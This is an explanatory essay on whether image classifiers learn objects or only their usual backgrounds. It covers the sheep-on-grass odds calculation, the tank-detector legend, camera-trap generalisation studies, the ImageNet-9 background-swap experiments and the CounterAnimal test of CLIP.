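# Object concepts in vision models: whether a classifier that recognises a sheep only on grass has learned what a sheep is

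## How an image classifier learns, and what "learning what a sheep is" could mean

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and assigns a score to every label on a fixed list. Classifiers that easily detect a sheep in a pasture often miss one indoors, and some detect sheep in pastures that have none, as in the photographs on Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness. These errors raise the question of whether such programs have learned what a sheep is or only what pictures of sheep usually look like.

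### Training on labelled photographs

An image classifier learns to recognise sheep from photographs that people have labelled, not from a rule that someone wrote. The network starts with more or less random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns pixels into scores. At each training step, it scores a batch of photographs, and a formula called the loss compares the scores with the labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Over time, the average loss across all the training photographs falls.

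That average contains no term for sheep as animals. It falls whenever the network picks up any pattern that goes with the label, such as grass, since sheep graze. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that such a pattern raises accuracy on test images if it holds in them too. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

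The order in which a network learns things also matters. If it learns to detect grass early, it can label most of the photographs correctly and confidently, and the loss on those photographs flattens out. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how little signal then remains to push the weights towards the animal itself, and the network overfits to the few photographs where grass doesn't help. It may in effect memorise the sheep on the road without learning anything that would help it recognise the next sheep on a road.

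A trained network is usually divided into two parts, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes. An encoder turns the pixels into a representation, which is a list of internal numbers, and a head predicts the label from that list. In a typical classifier, the head is a single last layer. Each number in the representation measures, roughly, how strongly some visual feature is present. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight for "sheep" and adds up the products to get the sheep score. A feature can therefore be present in the representation but hardly affect the score, because its weight is close to zero. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) ranks features by their importance for a label, calculated as the feature's average value over images to which the network gives that label, times its last-layer weight. *Is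 Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) observes that changing only the last layer's weights can alter which features count for each label.

### Core features and shortcuts

Singla and Feizi define core features as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition. For a sheep, these would include the animal's outline and fleece. A shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature", is a cue such as grass that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. To tell the two apart, Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers the images that most strongly activated a feature and asked whether the highlighted region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They classified each feature by majority vote.

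A later study, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), completed this exercise for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that much of the field uses to train classifiers. Workers judged five features per class. They found at least one shortcut in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were shortcuts. Judging more features per class could have raised the count of 357 but not lowered it.

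Ordinary testing does not reveal that a classifier relies on grass to recognise sheep. Developers usually hold back a random portion of their photographs as a test set, so if grass goes with sheep in the training portion, it does in the test portion too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it dropped to guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have passed the original test equally well. Telling such rules apart requires out-of-distribution images,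 which come from a different mix of objects and settings than the training images.

Some researchers define shortcuts by this difference in behaviour. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a feature that, during training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but in deployment carries no such information. This is close to the definition by meaning, but the two sometimes disagree. If a farmer uses the classifier only on her own fields, grass remains informative, so the formal definition no longer counts it as spurious, even though grass is not part of a sheep. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers object to a correlation on several grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm. Grass seems a clear case only because, for most purposes,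 the first three objections all apply.

### A sheep off the grass, in numbers

A small calculation shows why a network might rely on grass even if it can also detect sheep. Suppose half the training photographs show a sheep, and grass appears in 95% of those and 20% of the others. The network has also learned to detect a sheep-like shape, which is ten times as likely to appear in a photograph with a sheep as in one without. Assume the two cues are independent once we know whether a photograph contains a sheep, so that the presence of grass gives no further information about the shape.

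Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a photograph shows a sheep:

odds of a sheep = prior odds × shape ratio × grass ratio

Half the photographs show sheep, so the prior odds are 1. The grass ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 if there is grass, and 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, or 16 to 1 against, if there is none. Missing grass is therefore much stronger evidence against a sheep than grass is for one.

| Photograph | Shape ratio | Grass ratio | Odds of a sheep | Probability | Best answer |
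|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | 10 | 4.75 | 47.5 | 98% | sheep |
| Sheep off grass | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 38% | not sheep |
| Empty field | 0.3 | 4.75 | 1.425 | 59% | sheep |

The 0.3 in the last row represents weak shape evidence, perhaps a few pale boulders, that appears about three times as often in photographs without sheep as in photographs with them.

The second and third answers are wrong for these two photographs, but they are the best answers given the training mix. Of 100 photographs from that mix with a sheep-like shape and no grass, about 38 contain a sheep, and the other 62 contain dogs, rugs and so on. Answering "not sheep" for all of them produces 38 mistakes, while answering "sheep" produces 62. Of 100 photographs with grass and some pale lumps, about 59 contain a sheep, so "sheep" is the better answer. As long as the mix stays the same, a classifier that ignored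 grass would do worse on average. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) points out more generally that a predictor restricted to features with a stable relation to the label is unlikely to be the best one in any given setting.

If the classifier is moved to a collection in which grass is equally common with and without sheep, the correct grass ratio becomes 1 and the odds depend on shape alone: 10 to 1 for the sheep off grass (91%) and 0.3 to 1 for the empty field (23%). Both answers are now right, although only the weight on grass has changed and the shape detector is the same. The earlier error therefore does not show that the detector is missing. It does limit how good the detector can be, at least if the classifier combines its cues in the best way, because a shape ratio above 16 would have outweighed the missing grass.

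Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which is what the last layer of a real network does. 2.3 for the shape minus 2.8 for the missing grass gives about −0.5, and a negative total means "not sheep". *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that adding log odds in this way, with a correction for the prior, is correct when two cues are independent given the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found something similar in a trained network. On images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the scene and the bird. Independence is still an idealisation; for example, long grass hides a sheep's legs.

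The example also makes real networks look better than they are, because it assumes they use context optimally. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard network on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell dramatically, whereas the statistically optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the change. They attributed the network's extra sensitivity to availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature, as opposed to how reliably the feature predicts the label. In a simpler experiment with coloured circles and squares, the network relied more on the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds are large, so availability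 could explain much of networks' reliance on them.

Predictivity and availability are partly linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as the shortcut correlates more strongly with the true label. Excess reliance on the background makes it harder to infer from an error that the network lacks a shape detector, because a network can miss a sheep that an optimal classifier with the same detector would have found.

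### Three things the question could mean

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what the system does on a given occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that one passed test does not establish a capacity and one failed test does not rule it out. Both works are about language models, but the same point applies to a classifier that fails to recognise a sheep in a kitchen. However, "has learned what a sheep is" could refer to at least three capacities.

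The most modest sense is context-independent recognition, which means labelling sheep correctly wherever they appear. Only the classifier's output matters here. The natural test is to change the background while keeping the sheep the same, and check whether the label changes. If the label stays correct, that is evidence of context-independent recognition. A drop in accuracy is evidence against it, and so is labelling an empty pasture "sheep", because the classifier is then responding to the scenery. Cutting an animal out and pasting it onto another background leaves traces, which might lower accuracy on their own. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have the traces, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background.

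Recognition can also be partly independent of context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less well. Accuracy fell in all 35 models they tried, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best and worst matches. This is evidence that the models depend partly on context, but it falls far short of showing that they recognise only scenery.

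A network has a separate object representation if it encodes the sheep distinctly from its surroundings, whether or not its final answer uses that encoding. The classifier in the worked example has a separate object representation but lacks context-independent recognition. To test for such a representation, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's representation as input, to detect whether a sheep is present. Using this method, Kirichenko and colleagues could often decode the core feature even from networks that relied heavily on shortcuts. The probe's training images have to include sheep on and off grass in balanced numbers, or the probe may just learn to detect grass. Success under those conditions is good evidence that the network holds the information, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a simple probe can miss information encoded in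 a more complex way.

A probe's success also does not show that the network uses what it encodes. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer changes how much each feature contributes to the answer, but not what a probe could decode. Errors seem to occur both when the network encodes the right object and when it does not. Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. In some of its mistakes, many patches still carried evidence for the right object. In others there was little such evidence, and these accounted for most of the fall in accuracy as backgrounds became less fitting. The question therefore has to be settled by looking inside the network in each case.

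Knowledge of the kind requires much more. It means understanding what sheep are and do, beyond how they look, including that they are alive, that they eat the grass they stand on, that they run from dogs, and that a shorn sheep is still a sheep but a stuffed toy is not. Philosophers disagree about how much of this a person must know to have the concept. A classifier has almost no way to show such knowledge, because it can only score labels. It could label sheep perfectly in every setting while knowing only their outlines and fleece. Nor does the knowledge require the ability to label images, since a shepherd who has gone blind still knows what sheep are.

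The evidence therefore has to come from questions that appearance alone cannot answer, such as which way the flock will go when a dog comes through the gate. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses a test of roughly this kind. Two models predict whether an actor in a scene will go left or right. Both receive the names and positions of the things in the scene, but only one is also told whether the actor is animate. If that model predicts better, knowing whether the actor is animate adds useful information beyond names and positions. The researchers supplied this information, so the test can show that it is useful but not that a network has learned it from images. A network that learned to make such predictions by itself would be stronger evidence, provided the training videos contained no shortcuts. If the flock in those videos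 always ran away from the camera, correct predictions would be little evidence that the network had learned about sheep.

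## Failures seen in systems in use

Some of the best-known failures come from commercial products. In 2018, Janelle Shane gave photographs of green, treeless hills to Microsoft Azure's image service, which returned a caption and a list of tags for each one. The caption and tags for one landscape mentioned sheep, but Shane zoomed in and found none anywhere in the picture. A second photograph also got the tag "sheep", although the sheep Shane knew to be nearby were out of shot. It was also tagged "rainbow", probably because the scene was wet. Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that the service wrongly reported sheep in every landscape of this type.

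Using Azure and a second captioning program, NeuralTalk2, Shane also found the opposite error, in which sheep in unusual places were mislabelled. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leashes and sheep or goats in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep in water sometimes as birds or polar bears.

The wrong labels name furry animals that fit the scene. Cats are often in kitchens, dogs are carried and led by people, and polar bears are pale and swim. Shane's explanation is that fur plus green gives "sheep", while fur plus kitchen shapes gives "cat". The programs would then be combining evidence about the animal with evidence about the setting, much as in the calculation for the sheep off the grass. If so, the photographs are evidence against context-independent recognition, but they also suggest that the animal's appearance contributed to the label. In another example, the change was to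 the animal rather than the setting, and sheep that someone had painted orange were labelled as flowers.

Shane's photographs show that such failures happened in 2018, but not how often. She was looking for funny mistakes, so she did not record the successes, and she gave no count of the photographs she tried. Twenty bad captions could come from a useless product or a very good one, depending on whether she tried thirty photographs or twenty thousand.

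### The tank detector that probably never existed

Shane published her pictures, but the most famous story of this kind has much less evidence behind it. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny ones, so the network has learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

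Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The versions differ in almost every detail. In some, the network separates tanks from empty forest, and in others, American tanks from Russian ones or real tanks from plywood copies. It relies on cloud in some versions, and in others on the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. Gwern found no primary source and concluded that the story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. Those researchers had built their training set to avoid the problem.

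A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, has a real source, but retellings tend to omit that Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier badly on purpose. They wanted to see whether people would spot the flaw when they had a tool for explaining the classifier's answers. Gwern accepts that networks do pick up accidental patterns in their training data, but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger and that writers should use documented cases instead.

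### Cows on a beach and coyotes on camera

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documents such a case and measures how often the failure occurs. It opens with three photographs of cows and the five highest-scoring labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, gave to each. For cows in an Alpine pasture, "cow", "pasture" and "grass" all scored 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

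The figure became a standard illustration, and a similar example, the cow and the camel, recurs in writing on causal learning. The figure is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Clarifai scored each label separately, and the lowest of the five scores listed for the beach photograph was 0.97, so "cow" could have scored as high as about 0.97 and still been left off the list. The figure also consists of three chosen pictures, so it has the same problem as Shane's collection.

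The rest of the paper measures how often such failures happen, using images from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take a picture when they sense heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer picks the shot. Beery and her co-authors randomly chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images. Experts had labelled each image with one of 15 animal classes, such as "coyote" or "bird", or as empty. Staying in one region kept the species and vegetation broadly the same, so that the main difference between two cameras would be the place itself.

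The researchers trained a standard network on pictures that ten cameras took on even-numbered days and tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days. Alternating the days avoided putting different seasons into training and testing, as a single cut-off date would have done. They used nine other cameras only for testing and one more to help decide when to stop training.

On full images that contained an animal, the network was wrong 19.06% of the time at the familiar cameras and 41.04% of the time at the new ones. The error rates were almost the same when empty images were included (20.83% and 41.08%), so having to recognise empty scenes apparently hadn't pushed the network into memorising backgrounds.

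More training images from the same ten places would not have solved the problem either. In a supplementary run on images cropped to the animal, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

The two groups of cameras also photographed broadly similar animals overall, so Beery and colleagues thought that a change in the mix of species was probably not the explanation. But the mix varied from camera to camera. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, for example, the fence in front of it is a good clue to opossums at that spot but useless elsewhere. Every camera can have a local shortcut like this even when the two groups match on average.

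Other early studies found drops of similar size. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites work by Schneider and colleagues on Canadian parks, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

### What happens when the scenery is cropped away

If the network failed at new cameras because it relied on scenery, a classifier trained without the scenery should be as accurate at new cameras as at familiar ones. Beery and colleagues therefore trained and tested a second classifier on images cropped to rectangles that crowd workers had drawn around each animal.

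| Images | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Gap | Ratio | Right answers lost at new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 2.15 | 27% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 2.40 | 12% |

The absolute gap roughly halves, but the ratio of the two error rates rises slightly. The ratio can mislead because it makes any good classifier look fragile. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, triples the error. The last column, the share of familiar-camera accuracy lost at new cameras, gives a more favourable picture. But a substantial gap remains on every measure after most of the scenery is removed, so scenery can explain only part of it.

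Scenery may explain less of the failure than the halved gap suggests, because cropping also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every input to a square 299 pixels wide, so a coyote that spans a tenth of the frame's width is only about 30 pixels across in the full image, but nearly 299 in the crop. Something like this must be affecting the results, because cropping cut the error at familiar cameras from 19% to 8%, even though scenery was still a valid clue there and losing it should, if anything, have raised the error. Size still matters in newer systems. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) lists small animals among the things that remain difficult to classify.

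The rectangles still contain some ground and foliage around the animal, which could account for part of the remaining gap. The mistakes shown in the paper suggest other causes too. The network classified one bobcat as a cat in three successive frames, with an average confidence of 0.82, and another, in an unfamiliar pose, as a raccoon. Lighting and equipment also vary from place to place, with some cameras taking infrared pictures at night and others using a white flash. A network that had learned what a bobcat's coat looks like only in infrared might fail to recognise it under a white flash, even if it made no use of the background.

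Finding an animal carried over to new places better than naming it did. The researchers trained separate networks to draw a box around each animal, and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding animals without raising false alarms. The score was about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones. When the networks could use a burst of frames instead of a single one, it was about 85% at both. A network can evidently locate an animal in surroundings it has never seen and still fail to identify it.

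Later summaries sometimes overstate these results. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) says the study showed that a model learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations "rather than with the animals themselves". But with most of the scenery removed, the network still named about 80% of the animals correctly at cameras it had never trained on, which it could hardly have done without learning a good deal about what the animals look like.

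### Unseen sites in 2025 and 2026

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, retrained several newer models on the Caltech data behind the 2018 figures, with the images cropped to the animals. The most accurate was WildCLIP, which adapts CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, to camera traps. Its error was 8.3% at familiar cameras and 15.5% at new ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% in 2018. The comparison is rough because the two teams filtered the images differently, but it suggests that the improvement has come at new cameras and that about half the gap between the two error rates, or a little more, remains.

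Classifiers do much worse on photographs from another continent. Santamaria and colleagues trained CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra adjustable layers, on photographs from the Serengeti. It scored 84.77% on other Serengeti images, but only 27.45% and 16.17% on images from the two groups of Caltech cameras. Their own model, WildIng, uses a second program to describe each photograph in words, then compares both the image and that description with written descriptions of each species. Its score fell from 90.74% on the Serengeti images to 50.06% and 39.96% on the two Caltech groups.

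These large drops followed a change in species as well as scenery. The African collection has 46 classes and the American one 16, with different animals in them, so the models had to name species for which they had no training photographs. Species also differed in an older contest, described in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, where Beery, Morris and Perona (2019) reported 27.6% accuracy for a baseline trained mainly on the American Southwest and tested in Idaho. The Serengeti experiment does show clearly that narrow training can harm a model. CLIP scored higher on the Caltech cameras without any adapter (39.14% and 34.67%), so training on the African photographs had made it worse at recognising American animals.

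The same results also provide a check on the 2018 design, because none of the nine models compared had trained on the Caltech data and both groups of cameras were therefore new to them. All nine models did worse on the nine cameras that Beery and colleagues had reserved for testing, by 3.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Images from those cameras may be harder. If so, part of the gap found in 2018 could be due to how the cameras happened to be divided. One can't subtract one gap from the other to find how much, because these models make far more errors overall.

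A larger benchmark, iWildCam, reduces the role of such accidents. Its training images come from 243 cameras and its test images from 48 others, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Researchers score models by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. *WILDS* (2020) reported that the original baseline scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones.

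*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP scored 47.2 at familiar cameras and 35.6 at new ones. The method that did best at new cameras scored 49.6 and 38.1. Over six years, the gap has narrowed from 16 points to between 11 and 12. The low scores are partly due to labelling errors. Many labels apply to a whole burst of pictures, so an image labelled "deer" may have been taken after the deer left. These errors affect familiar and new cameras alike, so they don't obviously explain the gap.

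Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million images to recognise 2,498 categories. It works with a separate program, MegaDetector, which first finds the animals. In *Where wild things roam*, Birch and Morris (2026) report Google's own results on camera-trap projects kept out of training. The system found 99.4% of the images with animals in them, named a species 83% of the time and was right in 94.5% of those cases, so it gave the correct species about 78% of the time.

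In an outside test, Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, ran SpeciesNet on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, and it scored lower, at 53.0%. Most of the shortfall came from vague answers, not false ones. SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the images, and 93.6% of those names were correct. In another 31.7% it gave a broader label that was true, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as failures because a ranger waiting for an alert about buffalo would not have received one. But they are much milder failures than calling a sheep a cat when the question is what the system has learned about buffalo.

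In the same paper, Fergus reports that a regional model reached 90.1% accuracy on those photographs after training on only 52,292 African images from elsewhere. Its accuracy stayed between 89% and 92% in desert, savanna and woodland, which he takes as a sign that the model does not depend on the scenery of any one habitat. Many of its most common mistakes were between animals that look alike, such as impala and duiker or hyena and jackal, often in infrared pictures taken at night.

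Two other models trained on the same regional data reached only about 55%. They find and name animals in a single step, and they missed the animal in about a quarter of the images. The better model uses MegaDetector to find the animal, then names what is in the crop. Its advantage fits the 2018 result that finding animals transfers well, but its components were also trained on far larger image collections, so the two-step design may not explain the whole difference.

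A model can also appear to fail because its labels are broader than the test requires. In a British test, Fergus scored DeepFaune, a French-built model, at 56.5%, and a version he had adapted to British wildlife at 88.8%. DeepFaune has one label for all squirrels, but British conservationists need to separate red from grey. When he scored both models by DeepFaune's broader labels, the original got 91.4% and the adapted version still got 88.8%.

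Accuracy also varies widely between sites, which an average doesn't show. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model for identifying living things, at 546 cameras without further training on images from those cameras. They gave it a list of the species each camera might photograph. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

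Researchers also found that training a model on images from a location did not ensure that it would stay accurate there. When they retrained the model in the ordinary way on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the following period, average accuracy over a sample of 20 cameras dropped from 75.8% to 53.2%. Some species had appeared only a few times, and both the vegetation and the mix of animals kept changing. A more careful training method raised accuracy to 82.2%.

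### Why a new site does not identify the cue

Field tests like these are the right way to find out how often a system fails, at least for the kinds of sites they sample, but they are much less useful for finding out why. Suppose two classifiers both have an 8% error rate at familiar cameras and a 20% error rate at new ones. One relies on the fence behind the bobcat. The other does not use the fence, but has learned only what a bobcat's coat looks like in infrared. Moving to a new camera changes both the fence and the flash, so the two classifiers get the same score for different reasons.

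Researchers can narrow the possible explanations for a failure by choosing sites carefully. Beery and colleagues mostly ruled out unfamiliar species as a cause by staying in one region, and someone could repeat their test using only cameras with the same kind of flash. But the ground, the camera angle and the distance at which animals pass would still change together from one site to the next. Isolating the effect of the background requires an intervention that changes only the background, as Xiao and colleagues did with the pasted images in ImageNet-9.

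## Experiments that set object and context against each other

### Cutting objects out and pasting them elsewhere

For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. A standard program cut the object out of each photograph. To get the scenery without the object, they removed a rectangle around the object and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. A neural network could have filled the hole more convincingly, but it might have added a new insect to a flower, because insects in photographs are usually on flowers.

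They then made the two sets of pasted images described earlier, one with same-class backgrounds and one with random backgrounds from any of the nine classes.

Every model scored lower with random backgrounds than with same-class backgrounds. Models trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points, and models trained only on photographs from the nine classes lost 13 to 22. For ResNet-50, a standard network design, the larger loss came mostly from a higher score with same-class backgrounds, which was 89.9% after training on the nine classes and 82.3% after training on all of ImageNet. With random backgrounds, the scores were nearly equal, at 75.6% and 76.3%.

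Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the broader training reduces the gap. Dividing the nine classes into finer ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, and using sixteen times as many training photographs made no noticeable difference.

These gaps slightly understate the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class. When every background came from a wrong class, the ResNet-50 with the narrower training got 71.2%, nearly 19 points below its score with same-class backgrounds.

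In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified 40 to 50% of complete photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the objects in front of them, but a network trained on complete photographs might not use it. To test this more directly, the researchers showed such networks only the backgrounds. Models trained on the nine classes classified 42 to 46% of these images correctly, and ImageNet-trained models only 12 to 21%. Some of this success may come from the size of the patched area, which indicates how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against plain black still classified about 23% of the background images correctly.

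Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made it classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

However, this figure depends heavily on how many backgrounds one tries. If each background had only a 1% chance of making the network misclassify a given object, independently of the others, about 207 backgrounds would be enough to cause errors on 87.5% of the objects. Average accuracy is a better guide to ordinary use, and the ResNet-50 still classified about three-quarters of images correctly with random backgrounds.

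### What training on random backgrounds costs

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the pasted images. The table shows the accuracy of three networks on ordinary photographs and on the two kinds of pasted image.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
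| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

The network trained on random backgrounds makes almost no use of the background. It scores about the same whether the background fits the object or not, and does little better than chance on backgrounds with no object. It also beats the network trained on ordinary photographs by 18 points when backgrounds are random. This is good evidence that the same kind of network can learn to recognise objects without relying on the background if the backgrounds in its training images don't predict the object. But it is still wrong more than a quarter of the time, so recognising objects independently of context takes more than ignoring the background.

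Accuracy on ordinary photographs falls from 86.0% to 73.2% when the network learns to ignore the background. The network trained on cut-outs pasted onto same-class backgrounds did almost as badly, at 75.0%, although its training backgrounds were informative. Learning from crude cut-outs therefore seems to account for about 11 of the 13 points lost, and ignoring the background for only about 2. Ignoring the background may reduce accuracy only slightly when the classes are as different as dogs and fish, but it would probably reduce it more if the network had to separate sheep from goats.

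The damage from pasting also affects the paper's claim that about 35% of images need their background. Xiao and colleagues counted an image as needing its background if the network trained on ordinary photographs classified the whole image correctly but failed when they pasted the same object onto a random background. That network's accuracy had already fallen by 12 points when they used backgrounds from the same class. Context may explain some of that drop, since "bird" is a broad class and a duck can be pasted onto the background from a photograph of an owl. But rough edges and missing legs probably explain some of it too, so 35% is likely to be too high.

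The main weakness of this design is that the images are unnatural. Comparing two sets of pasted images cancels out any harm that pasting does equally to both, but pasting may harm one set more than the other. If a careless cut removes a bird's feet and tail, the bird is harder to recognise by shape, so the background has more influence on the classifier's answer. The gap between the two sets could then be larger than it would be for intact birds.

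### Polar bears on snow and on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided this problem by using unedited photographs. They focused mainly on CLIP, which consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Developers train the two together on a very large number of captioned images from the web, adjusting the weights so that each image's list is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions.

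To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a sheep", and picks the caption whose list of numbers is closest to the image's. CLIP can therefore recognise animals without further training on labelled photographs. Its many versions differ in the size of their networks and in the captioned pictures used to train them.

Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP's reputation for coping well with unusual images came partly from tests designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. They therefore built a new test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own weaknesses.

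The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs and those in which the animal did not fill most of the picture, then labelled the backgrounds by hand with terms such as snow, grass, water and rock. Next, they ran one version of CLIP on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers. They kept an animal only if CLIP's accuracy for it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with CLIP's best background went into the "easy" group, and those with its worst went into the "hard" group. The final collection has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

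The CLIP model used for this selection recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. Averaged over all the animals, its accuracy was 67.1% in the easy groups and 37.0% in the hard ones.

The collection includes one sheep, the bighorn, which the same model recognised 37.9% of the time on grass and 22.9% on rock. Bighorns live in the mountains, but they may seldom appear on rock in web pictures. Wang and colleagues checked the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name in LAION-5B, a web collection of the kind used to train CLIP. For the bighorn, they counted 20 with grass and 3 with rock. Across the 44 animals they tallied, the hard background was usually the rarer one, as one would expect if CLIP had learned which settings are typical. It was the more common one for seven animals, though often by only a few pictures.

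### How the selection affects the comparison

Choosing the groups by a model's own accuracy exaggerates that model's drop. Even if backgrounds had no effect, accuracy would differ between the groups by chance, and the group with the lower accuracy would always be labelled "hard".

Some of the 30-point drop seems to come from this. Three models with the same network design but different training pictures lost 22 to 24 points on the same photographs. The original model's drop also shrank, to 23.5 points, when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 different captions per label instead of using one. A larger CLIP model trained on the same pictures almost eliminated the bighorn's 15-point drop, scoring 67.4% on grass and 66.7% on rock.

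But every other version of CLIP also did worse on the hard groups, by 6.6 to 24.2 points, so the effect is not only an artefact of selection. ImageNet-trained models lost 7.7 to 20.3 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these models were more robust than CLIP to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal.

That conclusion is weak evidence about which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. The table gives the drop from the easy to the hard groups, in percentage points, for the two models used for selection and for two others that share the ViT-B/16 network design.

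| Model | Groups chosen with CLIP | Groups chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model used for selection | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each of the two selecting models does worst on the groups chosen using its own mistakes. In the ViT-B/16 pair, the ImageNet-trained model does clearly better on the original groups and slightly worse on the new ones. CounterAnimal therefore favours ImageNet-trained models. The two kinds of model also seem to have trouble with different settings. For instance, the hard background for an ostrich is water when the groups are chosen using CLIP's mistakes and rock when they are chosen using the ResNet-50's.

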